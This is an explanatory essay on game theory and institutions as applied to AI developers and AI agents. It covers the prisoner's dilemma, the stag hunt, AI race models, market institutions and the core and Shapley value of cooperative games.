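# Why cooperation between AI systems or AI developers may need institutions that competition does not

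## The claim, and the game theory needed to test it

In economics and game theory, cooperation means accepting some loss or risk to oneself for a joint gain. Competition means that each party pursues its own payoff against rivals, either in an unregulated race or in a market with rules. A large literature in economics links cooperation to institutions, which are, roughly, lasting arrangements of rules, monitoring or sanctions that change what the parties gain, know or can do. The same link comes up for artificial intelligence, where the parties may be frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) or LLM agents (large language models that take actions on someone's behalf). The claim is that such parties will compete if left alone, and will cooperate only if something extra is in place.

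The claim has two parts, that cooperation needs added structure and that competition doesn't, and either could be true without the other. A well-documented case of rivals cooperating without added structure would count against the first part but not the second, which depends on whether competition keeps working without courts, property rights and referees. Neither part implies that cooperation is good. Two firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, which economists call collusion.

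The economist Douglass North stated the first half of the claim more carefully. In *Institutions* (1991), he argued that people who want to maximise their wealth will usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others behaved in the past, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain when dealings are one-off, information is poor or there are many players. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the unconditional version. To see where the conditions come from, it helps to start with the case where none of the three favourable ones holds.

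### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, have each finished a new model. Each can hold it back for more safety testing (cooperate) or release it at once (defect). The payoffs below are invented, and real developers may face a quite different game. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

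| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets A 1 more whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, when each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, which is a game where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by not cooperating. The mathematician Albert Tucker made it up in 1950 for a seminar he gave to psychologists at Stanford, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*.

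Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies *s*, one per player, such that for every player *i* and every other strategy *r* that *i* could use,

payoff to *i* from *s* ≥ payoff to *i* from *s* with *i* alone switching to *r*.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. He also proved that no equilibrium contains a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than a particular alternative whatever the other players do. Neither result implies that an equilibrium is good for the players. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994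 economics prize, which Nash shared, Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples of collectively irrational outcomes that arise when each party acts rationally.

Players who are less calculating than this can still end up at a Nash equilibrium. In his doctoral dissertation, Nash offered a second interpretation of equilibrium, called "mass action", that went mostly unnoticed for decades. It imagines large populations playing the game repeatedly with randomly chosen partners. The players don't need to understand the game. They only need to notice which moves have paid better and drift towards them. The economist Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers whom Kuhn and colleagues record, showed that if such a process settles into a stable state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. If players only copy moves already in use, a population that starts out all cooperating will keep cooperating,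 because nobody tries anything else. But that state isn't stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first defector does better than everyone around it, and others start to copy it.

Cooperation therefore requires a change in the payoffs. One possibility is that the players care about each other. If each adds a fraction *w* of the other's payoff to its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 + 2*w*, against 3 for defecting, and cooperating with a defector is worth 3*w*, against 1 + *w* for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when *w* is above one half. This involves no institution, only a change in what the players want, and strictly speaking they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. It matters for AI agents because developers have some influence, though imperfect, over what an agent pursues.

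The other possibility is to leave the players just as selfish but fine them for defecting. Any fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, whatever the other player does. With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields −0.5, while cooperating yields 0. This illustrates North's remark that effective institutions "raise the benefits of cooperative solutions or the costs of defection". But someone has to notice the defection and collect the fine, and they need a reason to do so.

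### The stag hunt, where trust is enough

Some failures to cooperate have a different structure. In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can each catch a hare alone or work together to hunt a stag, which takes both of them.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 2, so cooperation holds without a fine. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to 0, so that outcome holds too. Individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt, as Skyrms puts it in *The Stag Hunt* (2003), the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag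 is worth 3*p* to A on average and hare is worth 2 for certain, so stag is at least as good when *p* is at least 2/3.

The confidence each hunter needs in the others rises quickly with the number of hunters required. Suppose a hunt needs ten hunters, all of whom must come, and each decides independently. Each hunter then has to believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that all nine others will come, which means each of them has to be about 96% likely to come. Skyrms also reports the general observation that cooperation is harder to achieve in a stag hunt with many people than with two.

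If A learns for certain that B will cooperate, A's best reply in the stag hunt is to cooperate too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A's best reply is still to defect and take 3, though repeated play can change this. So the stag hunt calls for assurance, some reason to believe that the others will cooperate, while the one-shot prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement. An inspector who can only report what each side is doing might be enough in the stag hunt but would be useless in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

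Outsiders can find it hard to tell which game people are in. If two developers both race ahead, and each insists that it would slow down if the other did, their behaviour fits either table. The game depends on which outcome A prefers most. If A would rather test alongside B than release while B tests, the game is a stag hunt, and A may be sincere. If A would most like to release while B tests, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and A still has every reason to say it would slow down if B did.

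Talking might help the hunters cooperate. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested this in laboratory games with two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. Without communication, players drifted to the worse equilibrium. When they could exchange non-binding messages beforehand, they moved towards the better one, but how much the messages helped depended on the payoffs. The results fit the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that an agreement is fragile when each player strictly prefers that the other keep it, regardless of what that player intends to do.

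Changing one number in the stag hunt can make promises uninformative. Suppose a hare hunter gets 2.5 when the other hunts stag, perhaps because there is less competition for hares. Both equilibria remain, but now even a hunter who intends to catch hares wants the other to hunt stag, and will therefore promise to hunt stag. Since honest and dishonest hunters make the same promise, it carries no information. In the original table, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by lying. The change also raises how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag before doing the same, from 2/3 to 4/5. Talking is therefore sometimes enough for assurance, but sometimes hunters need more, such as evidence that a liar could not produce.

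### What counts as an institution

Economists use "institution" in two ways, and the claim means something different under each. For North, institutions are constraints that people devise, often called "the rules of the game". They include formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as taboos, customs, traditions and codes of conduct.

Greif and Kingston (2011), in a survey also titled *Institutions*, compare this with a newer view, in which an institution is a pattern of behaviour that enforces itself. Their example against the rules view is the speed limit on Massachusetts highways. The legal limit is 65 miles per hour, but drivers widely ignore it. The police sometimes stop cars going 85 and never stop cars going 68. Drivers' expectations of the police and of each other, rather than the posted limit, explain this behaviour. Similarly, although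 the law requires people to drive on the right, they mostly do so because everyone else does and they want to avoid a crash. A law that put women on the right and men on the left would soon fail, whatever the penalty.

The political scientist Randall Calvert took this idea furthest. In a passage that Greif and Kingston quote, he wrote that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution", only rational behaviour given what people expect of others. Greif and Kingston find this too restrictive, because game theory alone gives little guidance on which equilibria to call institutions or on how they change. Greif defines an institution as a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that produces regular behaviour. Each individual has to take the system as given, although all of them together sustain it.

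The equilibrium view has an advantage when a group makes its own rules. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, describes the United States Senate, whose standing rules carry over from one Congress to the next and require a two-thirds vote to end debate on changing them. Shepsle imagines a majority leader who announces that the new Senate is a new body and the old rules have lapsed. If a bare majority backs the ruling, the rules have changed. Shepsle writes that a self-governing group "can break any promise it makes". An association of AI developers that policed itself would have the same problem.

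The equilibrium view, however, makes the claim untestable if it is used as a definition. If every stable, self-enforcing pattern is an institution, then lasting cooperation always has one, and so does lasting competition, because mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also self-enforcing. It would then be true by definition that cooperation needs institutions, and false by definition that competition does not. The claim can be tested only if a cooperative pattern could lack an institution, which is why the definition at the start referred to lasting arrangements of rules, monitoring or sanctions. We can still ask the equilibrium theorists' question of why anybody obeys, because defining a class of things and analysing how they work are separate jobs, as Hodgson (2015) points out in *On defining institutions*.

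An institution can exist without a designer. Greif, in *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, notes that social rules can emerge spontaneously, as norms do, or deliberately, through politics. His best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who employed each other as agents in distant ports. Letters carried news of anyone who cheated, and the other merchants then refused to deal with the cheat. They had a selfish reason to refuse, since someone already cast out has no reputation left to protect and will probably cheat again. The network grew largely out of the traders' history, without a founder's plan, but it included monitoring and sanctions, so the Maghribi are not an example of cooperation without institutions. Conversely, a deliberately designed rule can have no effect, as with the Massachusetts speed limit of 65 miles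 per hour when someone drives at 68.

### Binding agreements and self-enforcing ones

Game theory has a "cooperative" and a "non-cooperative" branch, names that are easily misread as describing how friendly the players are. Nash drew the distinction in 1951. In his non-cooperative theory, each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. In a cooperative game, the players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. John Harsanyi, looking back in a seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, based the distinction on enforcement alone. He called a game cooperative if the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and non-cooperative if they can't. Under his definition, players in a non-cooperative game can talk as much as they like, but their promises aren't binding.

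By this test, two hostile companies that sign a court-enforced settlement are in a cooperative game, while two friendly companies with a secret price-fixing deal are in a non-cooperative one, because no court will enforce their deal. The deal survives only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each company keeps it out of its own interest. A promise by both players to hunt stag can be self-enforcing, but a promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma cannot, because a player who breaks it while the other keeps it gets 3 instead of 2. If the promise were binding, both players would get 2.

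Cooperative game theory therefore takes for granted an enforcer of agreements, which is the hard part of the first half of the claim, and asks which coalitions form and how they divide the gains. Nash suggested joining the two branches by modelling the negotiation as part of a larger non-cooperative game, with every offer and threat as a move, and finding the equilibrium. The enforcer can be modelled in the same way. Judges and police officers have payoffs too, and Greif and Kingston insist that their conduct needs explaining like anyone else's. A contract then counts as binding if the modeller leaves the court outside the game, but if the judge is a player, it holds only as long as the judge, too, does better by enforcing it.

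## How much institutional support competition itself needs

A contract may depend on a judge who has some reason to enforce it, but whether competition needs similar support depends on the kind of competition. The claim that it needs none looks strongest for fights and races. Two gangs can fight over a street corner without any institution to support them, while two competing bakeries rely on leases, a currency and some confidence that neither will burn down the other's shop.

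### A contest for a prize

The standard model of such rivalry is the Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each of *n* rivals spends some effort on winning a prize worth *V*, nobody gets the effort back, and each rival's chance of the prize equals its share of the total effort. A rival that spends *x*, when everyone together spends *X*, can expect

*V* · *x*/*X* − *x*.

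One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so each rival adds effort until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² falls to 1, the cost of the unit. If all *n* rivals spend the same amount, *X* = *nx* and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

With four rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, wins a quarter of the time and nets 6.25 on average. Together they spend 75 to win 100. If all four halved their effort, each would have the same chance as before and would net about 15.6. But a rival that halves its effort alone sees its chance drop from 25% to about 14%, and nets only 4.9. An agreement to halve effort would not hold by itself either, because a rival that went back to 18.75 while the others kept their word would win 40% of the time and net 21.25. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a continuous range of moves instead of two. The problem gets worse as the number of rivals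 grows, because together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is half for two rivals and 90% for ten. In laboratory contests, people tend to spend even more than the formula predicts.

This derivation doesn't assume a court or a referee, only rivals who want the prize and have something to spend on it. But the prize's value, *V*, can depend on institutions. If the prize is a monopoly licence, an official has to award it and the state has to keep other sellers out. Institutions then have some indirect control over the competition, since halving *V* halves what everyone spends.

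### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI, in which teams compete by giving up safety rather than by spending money. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

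Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own AI riskier. More enmity also means less safety. A higher μ means more, because capability then counts for so much that cutting corners gains a team little.

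The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about each other's capability. When each team knows only its own, the weakest teams cut precautions the most, so disaster is most likely when every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions when the runner-up is close. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2.

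| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first. When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. It is never riskier than either of these for no team to know any team's capability, including its own.

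As in Tullock's contest, the race starts without any institution. But the model assumes conditions that favour racing. Each team chooses once, can't respond to what the others do, and can influence the outcome only by winning.

### Models in which the race is less inevitable

Racing isn't always bad for the racers, so a rule against it can do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour earns the most. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast as a careful one (*s* is now speed, not safety), but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. Suppose the final prize is close and much larger than any earnings along the way. If everyone ignores safety, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so developers as a group do better being careful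 only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Careful behaviour spreads only when *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize.

With *s* = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without a regulator. Below 33%, they cut corners and are better off for it. A rule that enforces safety improves on what they would do anyway only when the risk is between the two thresholds. Adding teams widens this middle range until no level of risk is high enough to make developers careful without a regulator. But when the prize is far off, Han and colleagues find cases where developers are too careful and would be better off with looser monitoring.

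That last result, like the conclusion about low risks, depends on whose welfare counts, and the model counts only the developers' own average payoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If outsiders bear part of the damage, the case for regulation starts at a risk below 33%, but we can't calculate how far below from the model.

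Rivals may also slow down without a regulator if they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and sign no contract. Each can change its speed of development at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is intermediate, racing is an equilibrium, but so is the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. This case resembles the stag hunt. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pausing still is.

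*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by argument instead of equations. It sets out the common view that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) puts its developers in a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing brings catastrophic risks, has benefits that may be smaller than they look, and makes opponents more likely to race as well. If that is right, racing isn't even in the racer's own interest. But the argument depends on how large the risks are, and developers may disagree about that.

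The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden for some time before release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so pausing is harder to sustain. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can stop for good but can't restart. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the extra profit from one more step, with the rival standing still, no longer outweighs the danger. In one example with illustrative parameter values, that point comes at 3.5 units of time, compared with 1.0 if the firms always split the prize evenly, so rivalry still carries them further into danger. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

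This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information makes things worse. But there, teams learn how close the race is just before making a single choice, and a close race gives them a reason to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms observe each other's conduct while there is still time to respond. A laboratory that published its benchmark scores but hid its plans might therefore give rivals a reason to skimp on safety without letting them respond to its conduct, though neither paper tests that combination. Faster detection of rivals' conduct can also do harm. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped, and so destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

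Competition can even produce too much delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately before deciding. An early release wins market share, which encourages both to release too soon. But it also reveals whether the technology is safe, and if the two systems are similar, a firm can learn this from its rival's release at no risk to itself. When private tests are imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even where both would earn more by releasing together. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the model's outcome shifts from premature release to this waiting, and then to neither firm releasing early even if they decided jointly.

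### What one careful developer can achieve

If a developer slows down alone, its rivals might slow down too or might take advantage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value, because a firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the paper for general readers.

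*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative estimates of how much labs slow down. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every domain. Three racing labs, each putting half its computing power into capability research, take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 6%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the others cut the share of computing power they put into capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

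The gap comes from how much extra safety a lab demands before it accepts a month's delay. For *N* racing labs, the required cut in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, π the size of the commercial prize relative to everything at stake, and κ how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. The *N* in the first term appears because each lab counts only its own share of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the requirement comes to about 8.3 percentage points per month of delay. Under the common rule it is just *r*, or 0.25.

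These figures are only as reliable as their inputs. Gan chose the value of κ at which labs would put half their computing power into research, rather than measuring it. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms. Below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed.

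In this model, halving the prize, π, while leaving κ unchanged cuts the research share of racing labs from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. But a lab that secretly withheld a discovery would regain its lead, so something would have to keep them all publishing.

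### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put about 340 people into a race with no regulator. In each round, the two members of a pair chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a large prize. That player could then lose everything, with a probability that rose the more often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

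Fernández Domingos and Han set out to test whether raising the maximum from 60% to 90%, or people's general appetite for risk, affected how often they chose Unsafe. They detected no effect of either. In analyses they added afterwards, people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. People also tended to become more careful when ahead and less careful when behind. If these findings hold up, the participants were reacting to each other more than following a dominant strategy, which leaves more room for mutual restraint than the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does.

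Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. All played by the same rules, so even without an institution, how hard AI agents race depends partly on which models are playing. But the low rates don't show that the cautious models understood the danger. When Pham and colleagues quizzed another, smaller model about the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

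### What a market rests on

Rivalry of this kind can therefore start without institutions, even if it doesn't always turn into a race. Markets are a harder case for the claim that competition can do without institutions. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that one part of economics studies people who voluntarily trade well-defined property rights. The benefits that economists usually credit to competition, such as low prices and better products, come from this kind of trade. Somebody or something has to define the rights and stop people from taking what isn't theirs.

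Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) models people who divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them, with no authority to restrain the fighting. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much this can waste. Two farmers can each grow 12 sacks of grain a year, but each sack's worth of effort spent fighting is a sack not grown. They fight over all the grain, and each farmer's share of it equals their share of the fighting. In equilibrium, each spends half the year fighting and ends up with 6 sacks instead of 12. Neither gains by cutting back alone, since a farmer who halved their fighting would end up with only 5 sacks. With three farmers, fighting takes up two thirds of the year.

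Hirshleifer's anarchy can be stable rather than chaotic, as long as a small advantage in fighting doesn't decide everything and people earn enough to survive. The farmers' case therefore supports half of the claim about competition, because their rivalry continues without institutions. But nobody would choose that rivalry over a market, and the third party who buys bread gets less bread.

Douglass North made a similar point about trade. In *Institutions*, he described the suq, the traditional bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, where quality is difficult to measure and traders bargain hard over every detail. Competition there is intense, but much of it goes into knowing more than the other party to the deal. In his Nobel lecture two years later, North remarked that piratical organisations will come into existence where the institutional framework rewards piracy. Rivals put their effort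 where it pays, which depends largely on the rules.

In *Unbundling Institutions* (2005), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tried to measure which rules matter most. They separated property rights institutions, which protect people from seizure by governments and powerful elites, from contracting institutions, which support private agreements between citizens. Rich countries can afford better courts, so simply comparing them with poor countries would show little about how much institutions contribute to wealth. They therefore studied former European colonies, using differences that predate modern incomes. Where many early settlers died, or where the local population was already dense, colonisers more often set up extractive regimes with few limits on rulers. A colony's legal tradition, common law or civil law, depended mostly on who colonised it and still affects how cumbersome its courts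 are.

Acemoglu and Johnson estimated, using only the variation that these historical differences explain, that stronger property rights institutions led to much higher income per head, more investment and more lending to private firms. Better contracting institutions had no clear effect on income or investment once property rights were accounted for. They mainly affected the form of finance, such as how much went through stock markets. Acemoglu and Johnson suggested that people can often adapt their dealings to bad courts, but have no comparable way to protect themselves from a ruler who can take everything.

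The method requires that settler deaths and early population density affect modern income only through institutions, but a region's diseases might well affect income directly. David Albouy (2012) also objected that many of the mortality figures came from outside the countries they were supposed to describe. And the outcomes studied are income and investment, not competition itself. Still, the results suggest that markets depend heavily on protection from seizure, and less on formal contract enforcement than one might expect.

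Smaller rules, such as those of a single exchange, also matter. In a well-known 1993 experiment, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. As long as the rules barred them from trading at a loss, the programs captured nearly all the available gains from trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market design, sums up the lesson as structure making up for the traders' limited rationality. If this is right, a market of AI agents could work well even with poor traders, but only because someone had written and enforced good trading rules.

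Secure property and enforceable contracts don't guarantee competition, though. Sellers could use both to run a cartel, signing an agreement on prices and having a court punish anyone who undercut it. Many market economies therefore refuse to enforce such agreements and punish firms for making them, though pricing algorithms may reach similar results without any agreement. AI developers already have most of the institutions a market needs. They own their chips, sell subscriptions and can sue each other, and the size of the prize they are racing for depends partly on those institutions. But they largely lack a rule that makes each of them bear the risk it imposes on everyone else, and the race models leave out such a rule too.

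### Rules that nobody designed

Someone who thinks competition takes care of itself can fairly reply that much of this structure grew without anyone planning it. Friedrich Hayek argued in *Rules and Order* (1973) that people followed common rules of conduct long before anyone thought of writing them down, and that much of commercial law began as the customs of merchants. Robert Sugden, in *Spontaneous Order* (1989), described how people in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast collected driftwood after storms. Whoever reached a stretch of shore first could gather the wood into piles and mark each pile as taken by putting two stones on top. If the owner hadn't removed a pile after two more high tides, anyone could have it.

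Game theory shows how such a rule can hold without police. Suppose a pile of wood is worth 10. If two people both insist on having it, they fight and each loses 10. If only one insists, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, they split it. Once everyone expects the first comer to insist and the latecomer to give way, a latecomer who insists loses 10 instead of getting nothing, and a first comer who gives way gets 5 instead of 10, so neither gains by breaking the rule.

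The opposite rule, under which the latecomer takes the wood, would enforce itself just as well, but nobody would then bother to gather any. So a rule that develops by itself needn't be useful. Hayek accepted that law that develops this way sometimes reaches a dead end and needs legislation to correct it. The driftwood rule also depends on a fight hurting both sides. A latecomer strong enough to win unhurt has no reason to respect the stones. Rules against cartels seem especially unlikely to develop this way, because the sellers are few and gain from the cartel, while each of the many customers loses too little to do much about it.

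Hayek and Sugden show that a market can do without a designer, but not that it can do without institutions. The villagers' rule that two stones on a pile of driftwood mark it as someone's property was an institution, as was the Maghribi traders' practice of shunning cheats. The claim that competition does not need institutions is therefore true only of harmful rivalry, whether rivals are spending as much as a prize is worth to win it, giving up safety or fighting over grain. Competition that benefits customers and other outsiders needs rules, planned or not, to stop rivals from seizing what others make, passing their risks on to everyone else or agreeing not to compete.

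## What cooperative game theory assumes and what it shows

Cooperative game theory can't settle whether cooperation needs institutions, because it assumes that something already enforces agreements. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that the theory mostly even assumes a coalition has already formed. Okada (2014) writes in *Cooperation and Institution in Games* that most models of bargaining also assume an agreement will hold once the players reach it. He points out that if nothing could enforce a deal, bargaining would be mere talk, and there would always be an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates.

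Assuming that enforcement is free and perfect helps identify other obstacles to cooperation. If rivals still fail to cooperate fully under that assumption, something other than weak enforcement is stopping them, and better enforcement won't fix it.

### When no division of the gains is stable

A coalition is any group of players, from a single player to all of them. The characteristic function, *v*, gives each coalition *S* a value *v*(*S*), the most its members can jointly guarantee themselves whatever the outsiders do. In the simplest version, the members can divide this value however they like, as they could with money.

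Suppose three developers, A, B and C, can save money by sharing safety tests instead of each running all of them. A developer working alone saves nothing, any two save 6 between them, and all three save 8. The third partner adds only 2, perhaps because the first two have already removed most of the duplication, but the total saving is still largest when all three join.

An equal split gives each developer about 2.67, but A and B can get 3 each by leaving C out. C would then get nothing, so it can offer A 4 to switch partners and keep 2 for itself. B can then offer C 3, and so on. The three can't settle on a contract to sign, so an enforcer who only upholds contracts has nothing to enforce and can't end the bidding.

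Game theorists describe this situation by saying that the core is empty. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. If *xᵢ* is what player *i* gets, a division is in the core when the payoffs add up to *v*(*N*), where *N* is the group of all players, and

sum of *xᵢ* over the members of *S* ≥ *v*(*S*), for every coalition *S*.

In the example, each of the three pairs must get at least 6. Adding the three conditions counts every developer twice, so twice the total must be at least 18 and the total at least 9, but the developers have only 8. If all three together saved 9, giving 3 to each would be stable, and if they saved more, they would have some room to bargain. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) uses the same game, with every number divided by eight, to show that a core can be empty even when larger groups earn more.

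Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found the general test. Imagine that each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. A coalition that operates for half the time needs half of every member's time, and earns half its value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than everyone working together full-time. In symbols, give each coalition a weight *w*(*S*) of at least 0, so that for each player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if

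Σ *w*(*S*)*v*(*S*) ≤ *v*(*N*)

for every such set of weights. If each pair of developers operates half the time, the timetable earns 3 × ½ × 6 = 9, which is more than 8, so the core is empty.

Players can sometimes put the timetable into practice. If three developers rotated through the pairs, each could save 3, and no pair could do better by leaving. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) calls the set of such arrangements the fractional core, which is never empty in games of this kind. But rotation only helps if the work can be split that way, which might not be possible if, for instance, the developers need to share one large test facility.

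This difficulty does not arise for markets in the standard theory. When people trade goods they own at prices that no individual can influence, the result is always in the core, as Serrano reports, and in a very large market the core contains almost no other outcomes. So the freedom to deal with someone else can lead to a stable outcome as well as prevent one. But the theory assumes that people own what they trade, and Hirshleifer's farmers lacked that institution of ownership.

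### A fair split may not be a stable one

Shapley proposed a way of dividing the gains that always gives exactly one answer. Imagine the players arriving in random order, with each getting whatever their arrival adds to the value of the group. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [(*s* − 1)!(*n* − *s*)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

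where the sum covers every coalition *S* that includes *i*, *s* is the size of *S* and *n* is the number of players. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions. It must pay out the whole gain, treat players alike if they contribute alike, pay nothing to a player who never contributes, and give the same result whether it divides two games separately or added together.

For the three developers, the first to arrive adds 0, the second 6 and the third 2. Averaged over all orders of arrival, each gets 8/3, or about 2.67. Any two of them then get about 5.33 together, but could get 6 by leaving.

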